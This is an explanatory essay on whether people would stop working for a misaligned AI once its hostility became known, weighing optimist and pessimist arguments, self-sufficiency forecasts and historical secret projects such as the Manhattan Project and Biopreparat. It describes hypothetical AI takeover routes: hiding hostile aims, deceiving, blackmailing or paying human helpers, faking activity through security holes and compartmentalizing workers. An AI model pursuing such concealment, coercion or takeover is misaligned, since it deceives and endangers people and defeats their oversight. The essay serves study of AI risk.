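# Whether People Would Stop Working for a Misaligned AI Once Its Hostility Was Known

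## The argument and its five premises

A misaligned AI is an AI system, or many of them acting together, that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that a capable enough one would try to take control of the world from people. A common reply is that it could not do this alone. People generate the electricity that computers run on, make their chips and repair the buildings that house them, so an AI at war with humanity would need its enemies to keep working for it. Optimists think it could pay or trick them only while its aims stayed hidden, and that open hostility would bring strikes, sabotage and mobilization (the shift of a society's people, industry and law to meet a threat). Pessimists answer that the AI could stay hidden, act through firms and governments that people already obey, or need people so briefly that their refusal would come too late.

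### Why an AI needs human work

Data centers and power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and heating and cooling technicians (Fortune, 2026). Software can detect that a cooling pump has failed, order a new one and write the instructions for fitting it, but somebody still has to carry the pump into the building. People also maintain the robots that already do some of this work.

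Self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems and their machines can maintain and expand themselves without human work. The period of dependence is the time before that, when a misaligned AI still needs human work to survive or grow. Ordinary businesses are trying to shorten this period. One AI lab offers free plumbing, electrical and heating repairs in three cities and records the work with wearable sensors to train robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. Data centers need much the same trades to keep running.

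Until then an AI has three ways to get work out of people:

- **Paid labor** is work that people do for money or another reward, whether or not they know who the employer is. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) was helping to run a convention when it noticed that the beer was running low, and it paid a person to deliver more, Semafor reported.
- **Deceived labor** is work that people do while misled about its purpose or about who directs it. An accounts clerk who pays a false invoice because the email seems to come from the finance director is doing deceived labor.
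- **Coerced labor** is work that people do under threat. A blackmailer who has stolen someone's private messages, and will publish them unless the victim runs an errand, is extracting coerced labor.

Paid and deceived labor can overlap. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed one day in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. The median pay was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the tasks came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page, yet the site's records marked nearly every poster as human, including the posters of all 99. Workers therefore could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI was paying them. AI agents did not necessarily post those 99 tasks, since people can use the software channels too, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge.

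News of the AI's hostility would affect the three kinds of workers differently. Deceived workers may change their minds at once. Paid workers who never asked about their employer would have to weigh the news against their wages. Coerced workers may have known all along, and the news would help them only if it led someone to remove the threat against them.

### The five premises

The optimist argument has five premises:

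1. **Need.** The misaligned AI still depends on the work of many people.
2. **Exposure.** While it does, evidence of its hostile acts or aims reaches people outside its circle of helpers.
3. **Recognition.** People correctly identify a hostile AI as the cause.
4. **Withdrawal.** Enough of the people it depends on stop working for it, or others stop them.
5. **Timing.** The withdrawal, and the defense that goes with it, take effect before the AI can do without those people.

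If all five premises hold, the AI loses work that it cannot replace and its takeover fails. If any one is false, the conclusion no longer follows. If the AI does not need human workers, a strike does not hurt it. Without exposure, nobody has a reason to strike. Exposure without recognition might look like a long blackout that everyone notices but most people blame on a foreign government, so the crews who restore the power are still working for the AI. People might also recognize the AI and keep working anyway, for the wages or out of fear. Finally, even a complete walkout does little if it starts a month after the AI stopped needing workers.

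Each pessimist reply is an objection to particular premises. The reply that the AI would hide is an objection to the exposure premise; a partial version, in which people see the damage but cannot agree on its cause, is an objection to recognition. The reply from captured institutions (firms, agencies or governments whose decisions an AI secretly controls while their staff follow normal orders) is mainly an objection to withdrawal. Staff may have heard that a hostile AI exists and still keep working, because nothing connects it with their own employer. The reply from brief dependence is an objection to timing and, if the dependence shrinks to almost nothing, to need as well.

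The conclusion requires every premise, so its probability is the chance of need, times the chance of exposure given need, and so on down the list. If each of the five premises is 90 percent likely, the whole argument is about 59 percent likely to hold. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent likely. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and the premises are far from independent. If an AI needs a great many people for years, more of them have a chance to notice something and there is more time to respond, so confidence in a large and lasting need should raise confidence in exposure and timing. If it needs only a few hundred people for six months, every later premise is weaker. Even if the argument fails, armies or other AI systems might stop the AI without a strike.

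Unlike the other premises, exposure is something the AI has some control over. An AI that understood the argument would have good reason to avoid open hostility for as long as it needed people. If it did so, the argument could be right about what follows exposure and still offer little protection.

### What "collapse" can mean

Optimists sometimes say that an AI's labor supply would collapse. This could describe three different outcomes:

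- All work for the AI stops.
- Work continues but falls below what the AI needs.
- The AI still gets the work it needs, but the work becomes dearer and slower.

The argument requires only that too few people keep working to meet the AI's needs. How large a strike that would take depends more on those needs than on the strikers' resolve. Suppose that 100,000 people tend the machines an AI relies on and 60,000 of them walk out, leaving 40,000. If the AI needs 30,000 workers, it survives. If it needs 50,000, it is 10,000 short and starts to fail once its spare parts and fuel run out. Skills matter too, because losing a few hundred specialists may do more damage than losing thousands of drivers.

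Let *L* be the amount of work the AI can get and *N* the amount it needs. Exposure reduces *L*, while automation reduces *N* until it reaches zero, when the AI is self-sufficient. The optimists are right if *L* drops below *N* before then and stays below it for longer than the AI's reserves last. Higher wages alone would do little to hinder an AI with plenty of money. Delay could matter more. If nervous contractors and extra inspections double the time it takes to build a robot factory, *N* stays high for longer and governments have more time to act.

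### Karnofsky's headquarters and Lee's objection

The 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early account of how an AI might get around people's refusal to work for it. Karnofsky imagined AI systems about as able as a skilled person working remotely, rather than systems with godlike intelligence. He assumed that training such a system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for 10^16 seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, a number he estimated at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. These copies could do remote work such as programming and trading, but not physical work such as an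 electrician's.

Karnofsky conceded that if it became obvious to everyone that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. The AIs would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters", meaning property under their control where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He listed several ways to get one. The AIs could recruit human allies by deception, by blackmail, or by sincere promises of good treatment after the AIs took charge. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only property owned by humans. AIs inside a company could instead exploit security holes to fake their activity, appearing to earn profits for the firm while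 using its servers as the headquarters. The AIs might also make a deal with a government.

Once established, the headquarters could grow until it seemed too dangerous to attack, as many small countries do today. People would see that the AIs there wanted autonomy and did some unethical things, but they might not see the full scale of the threat.

This scenario challenges nearly every premise. The faked activity prevents exposure, the ambiguity prevents recognition, and allies bound by threats or promises do not withdraw. Deterrence would protect the site while it grew, which bears on timing. Karnofsky did not estimate how many people all this would take. Cold Takes presents the details as speculative examples, and it describes least the step from rented servers to weapons factories, which would need the most human labor.

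The journalist Timothy B. Lee attacked that step in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 essay in Understanding AI. He argued that intelligence does not bring control of the world without manpower and infrastructure. His example was the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that such a weapon was possible, but building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help, and would then have to keep control of what its helpers built. Lee thought it might trick some gullible people out of money or secrets, but he found it hard to imagine many people working for it over months or years while hiding the project from their families. He also argued that an AI that killed everyone with a virus would lose the staff who keep its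 data centers online.

In the comments under the essay, Lee responded directly to Karnofsky's post. He granted the AI a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The AI would also have to recruit skilled workers to build killer robots, and Lee's central claim, in Understanding AI, is that "people are going to figure out what they're building and get suspicious." Some would report it, and the government would probably shut the plant down before the robot army was large enough to be dangerous. A remote island would first need ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract notice. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee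 conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

In Lee's version, the workers themselves bring about the exposure before any attack, which makes the objection stronger than a forecast of strikes after a war has begun. The objection also depends less, at least at first, on anyone recognizing that the employer is an AI, because a government will raid an illegal arms factory whether it suspects an AI, a cartel or a foreign state. But a raid closes only one site. To stop the AI from hiring again elsewhere, somebody has to find out who the employer was.

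The objection is strongest against a conspicuous project. Workers at a robot-weapons plant could figure out what was going on, but a technician who replaces a server in an ordinary data center does the same job whoever controls the software. One reader in the same thread made a similar point about an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as a machine directs. An AI that controlled the machine would not need loyal conspirators, because millions of people already take direction from such systems. The reply in the thread was that traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones are a long way from taking over the world. Another reader expected the first sign of such a plot to unite humanity in a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The thread already contained both the captured-institutions reply and the optimists' forecast of mobilization,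 but it offered no evidence for either.

### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the pessimist case, addressed how an AI could act in the physical world in an online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* It says an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The supplement also notes that when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had not tried to recruit them. This is some evidence against Lee's doubt that an AI could inspire loyalty. It is only weak evidence that people would keep working for an AI they knew was hostile, since complaining to a company takes far less commitment than working secretly for a known enemy for months.

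*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people can gradually lose their influence as AI replaces human labor and thought in the economy, culture and government, because voting and consumer choice no longer control much. In that case there might be no hostile act to expose, and ordinary business decisions would reduce the need for human workers.

Michael Vermeer of the policy research organization RAND wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists his four conditions for extinction: the AI would have to want it, control the necessary tools, persuade people to help while it stayed hidden, and operate independently after society collapsed. The Sociable describes the last condition as surviving without human maintainers.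 Vermeer's argument requires the AI to meet every condition, while the optimists' argument requires all five premises to hold. But his conditions apply only to extinction. An AI that wanted to rule people rather than kill them could keep its maintainers, so it would not need to be self-sufficient.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns of such dangers, replied that once people had lost control they would probably not regain it, so the AI could take its time carrying out its plans. If that is right, a long period in which the AI depends on human work protects people only if they can still withdraw that work.

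Lee returned to this question in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They considered a society in which an AI makes every important decision and people with cameras and earpieces do as it tells them. Lee thought this would become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, but he did not think people "would put up with that" and hoped they wouldn't. Cotra argued that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, whatever everyone else decides.

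## How many people an AI would need, and for how long

AI systems still need people, since none can mine copper or replace a burnt-out transformer without them. It is much harder to say how many people an AI needs and for how many more years.

### What counts as self-sufficient

In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AIs run on, the factories and power plants that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything. The AIs would have to replace equipment as it wore out and also expand, which eventually means mining quartz, etching chips and putting up buildings.

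Even an AI that understood a power plant perfectly would still need the staff if the plant had no robots for it to operate. Cotra expects this period of dependence to be short. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when robots do much of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. Workers considering a strike during that period could not tell whether it would still help.

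Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks, so she does not treat self-sufficiency as a condition for every takeover.

### From tens of millions to a few thousand

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee did not dispute the figure, and Cotra said she wanted someone to map the whole production chain and track the number over time. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Chip factories also need roads and water, and their workers need food, so it is unclear where such a map should stop.

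The number of people an AI needs could fall long before robots can do everything. In Cotra's weaker milestone, only a thousand people with cameras and earpieces sustain the whole AI population by doing unskilled physical labor. The AI supplies the expertise, so it no longer needs trained chip workers. This would weaken strikes even if the AI still needed many workers, because it could replace a striking specialist with almost anyone willing to follow instructions.

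Lee thought an AI would need tens of millions of people because the tasks robots couldn't finish alone would be scattered. Even if a robot did 99 percent of a job, he argued, somebody would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile, up a particular telephone pole or in a particular crawl space. He added that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week, since it could keep repairing them. Cotra answered that she was imagining millions of bodies, nearly all of them robots, with a few thousand people doing what the robots couldn't. Lee still thought thousands was too low, though he did not know whether the right number was millions or hundreds of millions.

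Lee's other reply is that people would not put up with living this way, and this disagreement affects how much protection that would offer. Ten million workers are about one in 800 of the world's population, so an AI that needed that many would struggle to find them if nearly everyone refused. If it needed only a thousand, about one in eight million, it could still find enough coerced people or willing defectors even if almost everyone refused.

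In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in the decline of human labor:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something in a sector without people. Farming has not reached this stage, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work with them.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

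Before the AI production chain reaches adequacy, a complete and lasting walkout would eventually stop it. Once it reaches adequacy, a walkout would only slow it down, and at supremacy a walkout would help the AI.

Even some forecasts of a very fast transition start with a large workforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he expected superintelligent AIs to begin by paying millions of people to build things in special economic zones. Many of the workers could be unskilled, because an AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Meanwhile, the AIs' owners would buy car factories and convert them to make robots, which would build more factories. In this scenario, the AIs might not need the human workers for long, and the workers' employer would look like an ordinary rich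 company.

### Down the supply chain

A walkout would hurt an AI much sooner in some parts of its supply chain than in others, and electricity is among the most urgent. It depends on plant operators, control-room staff and line crews, who train for years, often on equipment particular to one plant or region. Gas plants usually burn fuel about as fast as pipelines deliver it, while coal plants typically keep several weeks' supply or more, and nuclear reactors commonly run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. But a grid without operators could fail while coal plants still had plenty of fuel. A data center's backup generators would then typically run for a day or a few days before someone had to bring more diesel.

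Servers can overheat within minutes if cooling stops, so data centers install spare pumps and chillers. Heating and cooling technicians maintain the equipment. They are skilled but not rare, because offices, supermarkets and hospitals also employ them, and an AI with plenty of money could outbid other employers. If a data center's technicians all left, the cooling might run normally until more pumps or chillers had failed than the spares could replace.

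Chip workers are much harder to replace, but an AI could do without them for longer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*. The same post says a new chip factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is unwritten. Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AIs on these tasks, and that a generally capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

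If every chipmaker quit tomorrow, an AI would lose its supply of new chips but could run for years on those it had. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of chips at about five to seven years. It also argues that an AI could not safely rely on its own ability to run a chip factory or a power grid until it had tested that ability, and that people would notice such a test far more easily than bad intentions inside a model. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. An AI might, for example, run its chips more gently and salvage parts from idle machines.

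A halt in mining would take even longer to matter, except at mines that supply fuel, because manufacturers hold stocks of metal and scrap contains much more. Kokotajlo imagined people taking cars apart for materials. Still, miners and engineers know their own deposits and equipment, and the high-purity quartz used for chips comes from a few specialized mines.

Transport depends on drivers, dockworkers and ship crews, whose skills are more common than a chip engineer's. Driverless vehicles could replace some of them, but Lee expected Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis, to need years to expand. Self-driving trucks also still need people to unload them. A transport strike would harm the other links in the chain by stopping deliveries of diesel within days and of spare parts over the following weeks or months.

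All of these links need repair crews. Inside a data center, technicians replace failed servers, and software can move work to the working ones, so a repair strike would reduce the AI's capacity gradually rather than shut it down at once. Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is for sustaining the AI population at its present size, but an AI could deliberately shrink that population. A much smaller one, running on a few racks of chips with their own solar panels and a store of spare parts, might wait out a strike with very little help, though it would have far less computing power for research or for running robots during that time.

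### Work that keeps everyone else alive

Much of this labor serves the rest of society too. Fortune points out that maintenance crews keep water systems running as well as data centers and power grids. Grid operators who walk out to stop an AI also cut off power to hospitals, water pumps and their own homes. Hospitals have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries.

The strikes that would hurt an AI fastest are often the ones that would do the most harm to other people. Power crews could hurt it within days by stopping work, but the harm to others would give them the strongest moral reason to stay. A month-long strike by chip engineers would endanger few patients, but the AI would barely need their work during that month.

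A narrower refusal could avoid some of this. Large data centers often have their own substations, so a utility may be able to disconnect one without blacking out the surrounding city. Data-center technicians could also walk out while the grid stayed up. Both options require people to know which data centers the AI is using, and those buildings may also hold hospital records and payment systems. A narrow refusal would be much harder if the AI were spread across many ordinary data centers.

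### How long the need might last

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee and Cotra both expect AI to get much smarter, and they disagree mostly about robots. Lee's example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years ago he thought these robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he could think of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He thinks humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and the durability of human bodies, and that going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. In the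 meantime, he expects factories to pair simpler machines with a person who carries the parts and does the repairs. Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back. If she is right, smarter AI would make existing robot bodies more useful, and growth in their production would matter more.

Most factory robots today are specialized machines of the kind Lee describes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 more in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

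Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a small base. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Over 60 percent went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) that shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and that robots serving customers in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the latest growth.

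Many industrial humanoid robot projects are still trials or plans. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). BMW is testing humanoids at its Spartanburg plant, though experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that efficiency gains may disappoint. Owens reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) that Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot and might ship it to customers in 2027.

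Humanoids are also getting better at unfamiliar work. The robot maker Figure tested its robots on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior. A robot that fails nearly half the time still could not take over from a line crew. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese state-owned companies have already ordered humanoids for places such as power plants and data centers, but also described the robots as expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured settings.

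Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. That rise has started, and Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. If shipments kept tripling, they would pass ten million a year in 2031. This growth supports Cotra's view more than Lee's. But five more years of tripling is a lot to assume, and shipment figures don't measure how long the robots last or what they cost to repair, which Lee considers just as important.

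Forecast dates for AI's intellectual abilities moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Once such a coder exists, a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second-quarter update shortened the group's timelines only slightly, but better modeling and evidence left the group somewhat more confident in them.

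These forecasts matter to how long an AI would need people, even though they do not predict when robots will run mines or repair power lines, because Cotra expects automated research to come first and to speed up everything after it. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and that parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn physical trades from far less data, so the main remaining task would be building enough machines for them to operate. Lee can accept most of this and still expect a long delay, because he thinks building and repairing those machines will be slow.

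### The case for needing almost nobody

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might not need a robot workforce. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they suggest "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" might be enough.

How many people an AI would need, and for how long, depends on a technology that does not exist yet. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could design microscopic factories that copy themselves using sunlight, and others that build almost any machine on instruction. Their evidence comes from biology. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories whose numbers can double in less than a day. Like other living cells, they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and proteins can help make harder materials such as bone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could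 do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes that each help on their own. Evolution also relies mostly on proteins, which fold and hold their shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond.

Algae show that self-copying solar factories are physically possible, but not how long it would take to invent one that could make chips or robots. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run physical experiments, but they doubt this would slow a superintelligence much. They expect it to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. But faster thinking would not make cells grow faster. If the research took many rounds of experiments and new equipment, the AI could need a large laboratory staff instead of the two assistants. Lee thought a radically different technology might take decades to develop, while Cotra would not give this route a very low probability.

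If no such technology arrives, the AI needs a much larger operation, with many more than two assistants. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that gains power in one country through social manipulation and human cooperation, then builds a large robotic infrastructure there before attacking other countries.

Even in the biolab scenario, the AI relies on far more people than its two helpers. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure", using existing computers, robots and DNA laboratories until it had something better. Until then, power crews and cooling technicians would keep it running just by doing their normal jobs. A general strike could still hurt this AI, but two people working in a biology lab would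 give the strikers very little warning.

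## Workers who do not know what they are building

Lee expected workers at a robot-weapons plant to figure out what they were making and report it. Governments and smugglers have run large secret projects that their own workers did not understand, and these projects are some evidence on whether Lee was right. Organizers usually keep workers from understanding a project through compartmentalization, which means dividing it so that each worker knows only what their task requires.

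### Product, purpose and employer

Workers may not know what they are making, what it is for, or whom they are making it for. A machinist may know a part's exact dimensions but not that it will go into a weapon. In an interview in the oral history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, a foreman at a wartime uranium plant recalled that he had learned what his crew of fifty women was producing but not what it was for. He did know that he was working for his own country's war effort.

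An AI would mainly need to hide the purpose of the work and the identity of the employer. The product could be something ordinary, such as server racks or warehouse robots, which nobody would have to lie about. That might make the AI's task easier than hiding a bomb factory. But people will do a lot of unexplained work for an employer they trust, and an AI would have to earn that trust or work through someone who already has it.

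### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was little more than a plan in late 1942. Less than two years later it had 125,310 employees. Far more people worked on it in total, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) estimated from the project's personnel records that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war.

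More than 22,000 people worked at Y-12, a uranium plant in the secret city of Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the plant's historian, Ray Smith, only about 100 of them, the chemists, would have known that the material was uranium. One laundry worker's job was to hold clean uniforms up to an instrument and send back any that made it click. She found out after Hiroshima that she had been checking them for radiation.

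Workers did notice odd things. George Turner, who managed workers at Oak Ridge, recalled in a 1947 radio program that one man had watched two smokestacks for two months without seeing any smoke. The man decided something funny was going on and said he was getting out. The stacks were air intakes, so he was right that they produced no smoke, but he could not have inferred a bomb from that. Rumors spread in the absence of facts, including one that Oak Ridge was a model socialist community created by Eleanor Roosevelt.

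The Army also had workers watch each other. At a postwar club meeting, one man said he had been required to write down any talk he overheard about the project and mail it to the "ACME Finance Company". He asked whether anyone else had done this, and about half the room raised their hands, Smith writes. The federal Office of Censorship also asked newspapers and broadcasters in June 1943 not to mention atomic research. Business Week still printed an article that year about the laundry of a secret Army project.

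Army agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks of project information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

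Germany and Japan heard rumors but never got a spy inside the Manhattan Project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. But the Soviet Union learned of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin that British and American publications on fission had suddenly dropped off. Later Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed secrets to Moscow from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and none knew about the other two. Most of the project's spies volunteered out of political conviction rather than for money. OSTI estimates that they sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months.

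These leaks left nearly all the workers at Oak Ridge as ignorant as before, because Soviet intelligence wanted to use the secret and had no reason to publish it. The spies also kept doing their jobs, since they would have lost their access if they quit. An insider who discovered an AI's plans might likewise tell a rival government that preferred to keep the discovery to itself.

President Truman ended the secrecy by announcing the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and most Oak Ridge workers learned the truth from that day's newspapers. More than 10,000 people left the project at the end of the war. It is hard to tell how many of them left because they objected to the bomb, since the war had ended and much of the work was done. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Legacy*, the writer Denise Kiernan says some people at Oak Ridge felt proud, while others began to worry about their own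 exposure to radiation. Willie Daniels, who had worked at the Hanford site in Washington state, said that if the workers had known what they were doing, some "would have been frightened and left." But Daniels took another job at Hanford after the war and stayed until he retired, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *After the War*.

Scientists who already knew about the bomb had an earlier chance to object. In July 1945, 155 of the project's staff signed Szilard's petition for a peaceful demonstration before any use in war. The petition never reached Truman. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Veterans Reflect on the Bomb*, Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, remembered that many people left as soon as the war in Europe was over, because they had been working to deter Hitler. Her recollection gives the optimists some support, because some people who understood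 the work stopped once they no longer believed in its purpose.

Most Manhattan Project workers, though, supported the war, and the project's official history attributed their silence largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. In August 1945 they learned that an employer they already supported had built a terrible weapon, which is very different from learning that they had been working for the enemy. The project shows that half a million people can work on something for about three years without most of them knowing what it is, but it is poor evidence about what they would do after discovering that their employer was hostile.

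The personnel records give a less obvious reason to doubt that resignations would stop a misaligned AI's project. Construction turnover at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, and three workers resigned for every one the managers fired. Most resigned for everyday reasons such as illness, a move or another job, and the project still finished in time for the war. An employer that can replace a fifth of its builders every month can keep going when many uneasy workers leave, as long as they don't leave together.

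### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for much longer. In 1973, a year after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, it established Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization for medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* puts the organization's staff at over 40,000, about 9,000 of them scientists, at some forty sites. Roughly half the staff developed new weapons, and the other half worked on cures and antidotes. The medical work made the cover story unusually good, because a visitor or new recruit could see that it was real.

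Even senior Biopreparat employees lacked the clearances to learn about top-level decisions on biological weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). They learned some of this information from military scientists, who let it slip while working or relaxing with them.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, was at first deceived himself. In 1974 the defense ministry offered him his own laboratory with an unlimited budget, and he recruited 400 scientists for what he thought was basic research, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). He realized the laboratory's purpose only after it was running. Nobody told him directly, but he told The Spectator (1993) that he had discovered the program's aims from top-secret documents sent to him. His institute began its work in earnest in 1980, and he defected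 to Britain in October 1989. He may therefore have run a weapons institute for most of a decade after learning what it was, though he said he learned only after defecting that the work violated a treaty.

An accident had nearly exposed the program ten years earlier, in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological weapons plant, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the plant but could not prove it was responsible. They learned the full size of the program only from senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

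The work continued even after Pasechnik defected. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, but Soviet leaders decided to keep lying. That August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's notes for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the line "We have no biological weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, ordered the offensive program to stop and publicly admitted that it had existed.

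No mass walkout preceded that order. A few scientists defected, and others who stayed in Russia began to talk after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Zilinskas writes that none of the military officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Biopreparat is stronger evidence against the optimists than anything from Oak Ridge, because many of its scientists knew they were developing weapons and kept working. But they lived in a police state and thought of the weapons as their own country's. Some of them might have refused the same work for a foreign enemy, or for an AI that threatened everyone, including their families.

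The scientists who talked all came from the civilian side. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the military part was larger and more important and remains unknown to outsiders, so its secrets may have been even better kept.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, also ran a smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya from the late 1980s until 2003. The network is a closer comparison to an AI hiring contractors, because ordinary workshops did much of the manufacturing. A few dozen people at the center placed orders in Europe, Asia and Africa, often through front companies in Dubai, and the orders looked like routine industrial business.

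One supplier, a Malaysian engineering firm called SCOPE, made metal parts for a Dubai company and shipped them in 2002 and 2003. Malaysian police concluded in February 2004 that the firm had not known the parts were for Libya's nuclear program, and that its staff had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom the network had placed in the factory, kept control of the drawings and took them with him when he left. The machinists knew the parts in precise detail without knowing their purpose or the real customer.

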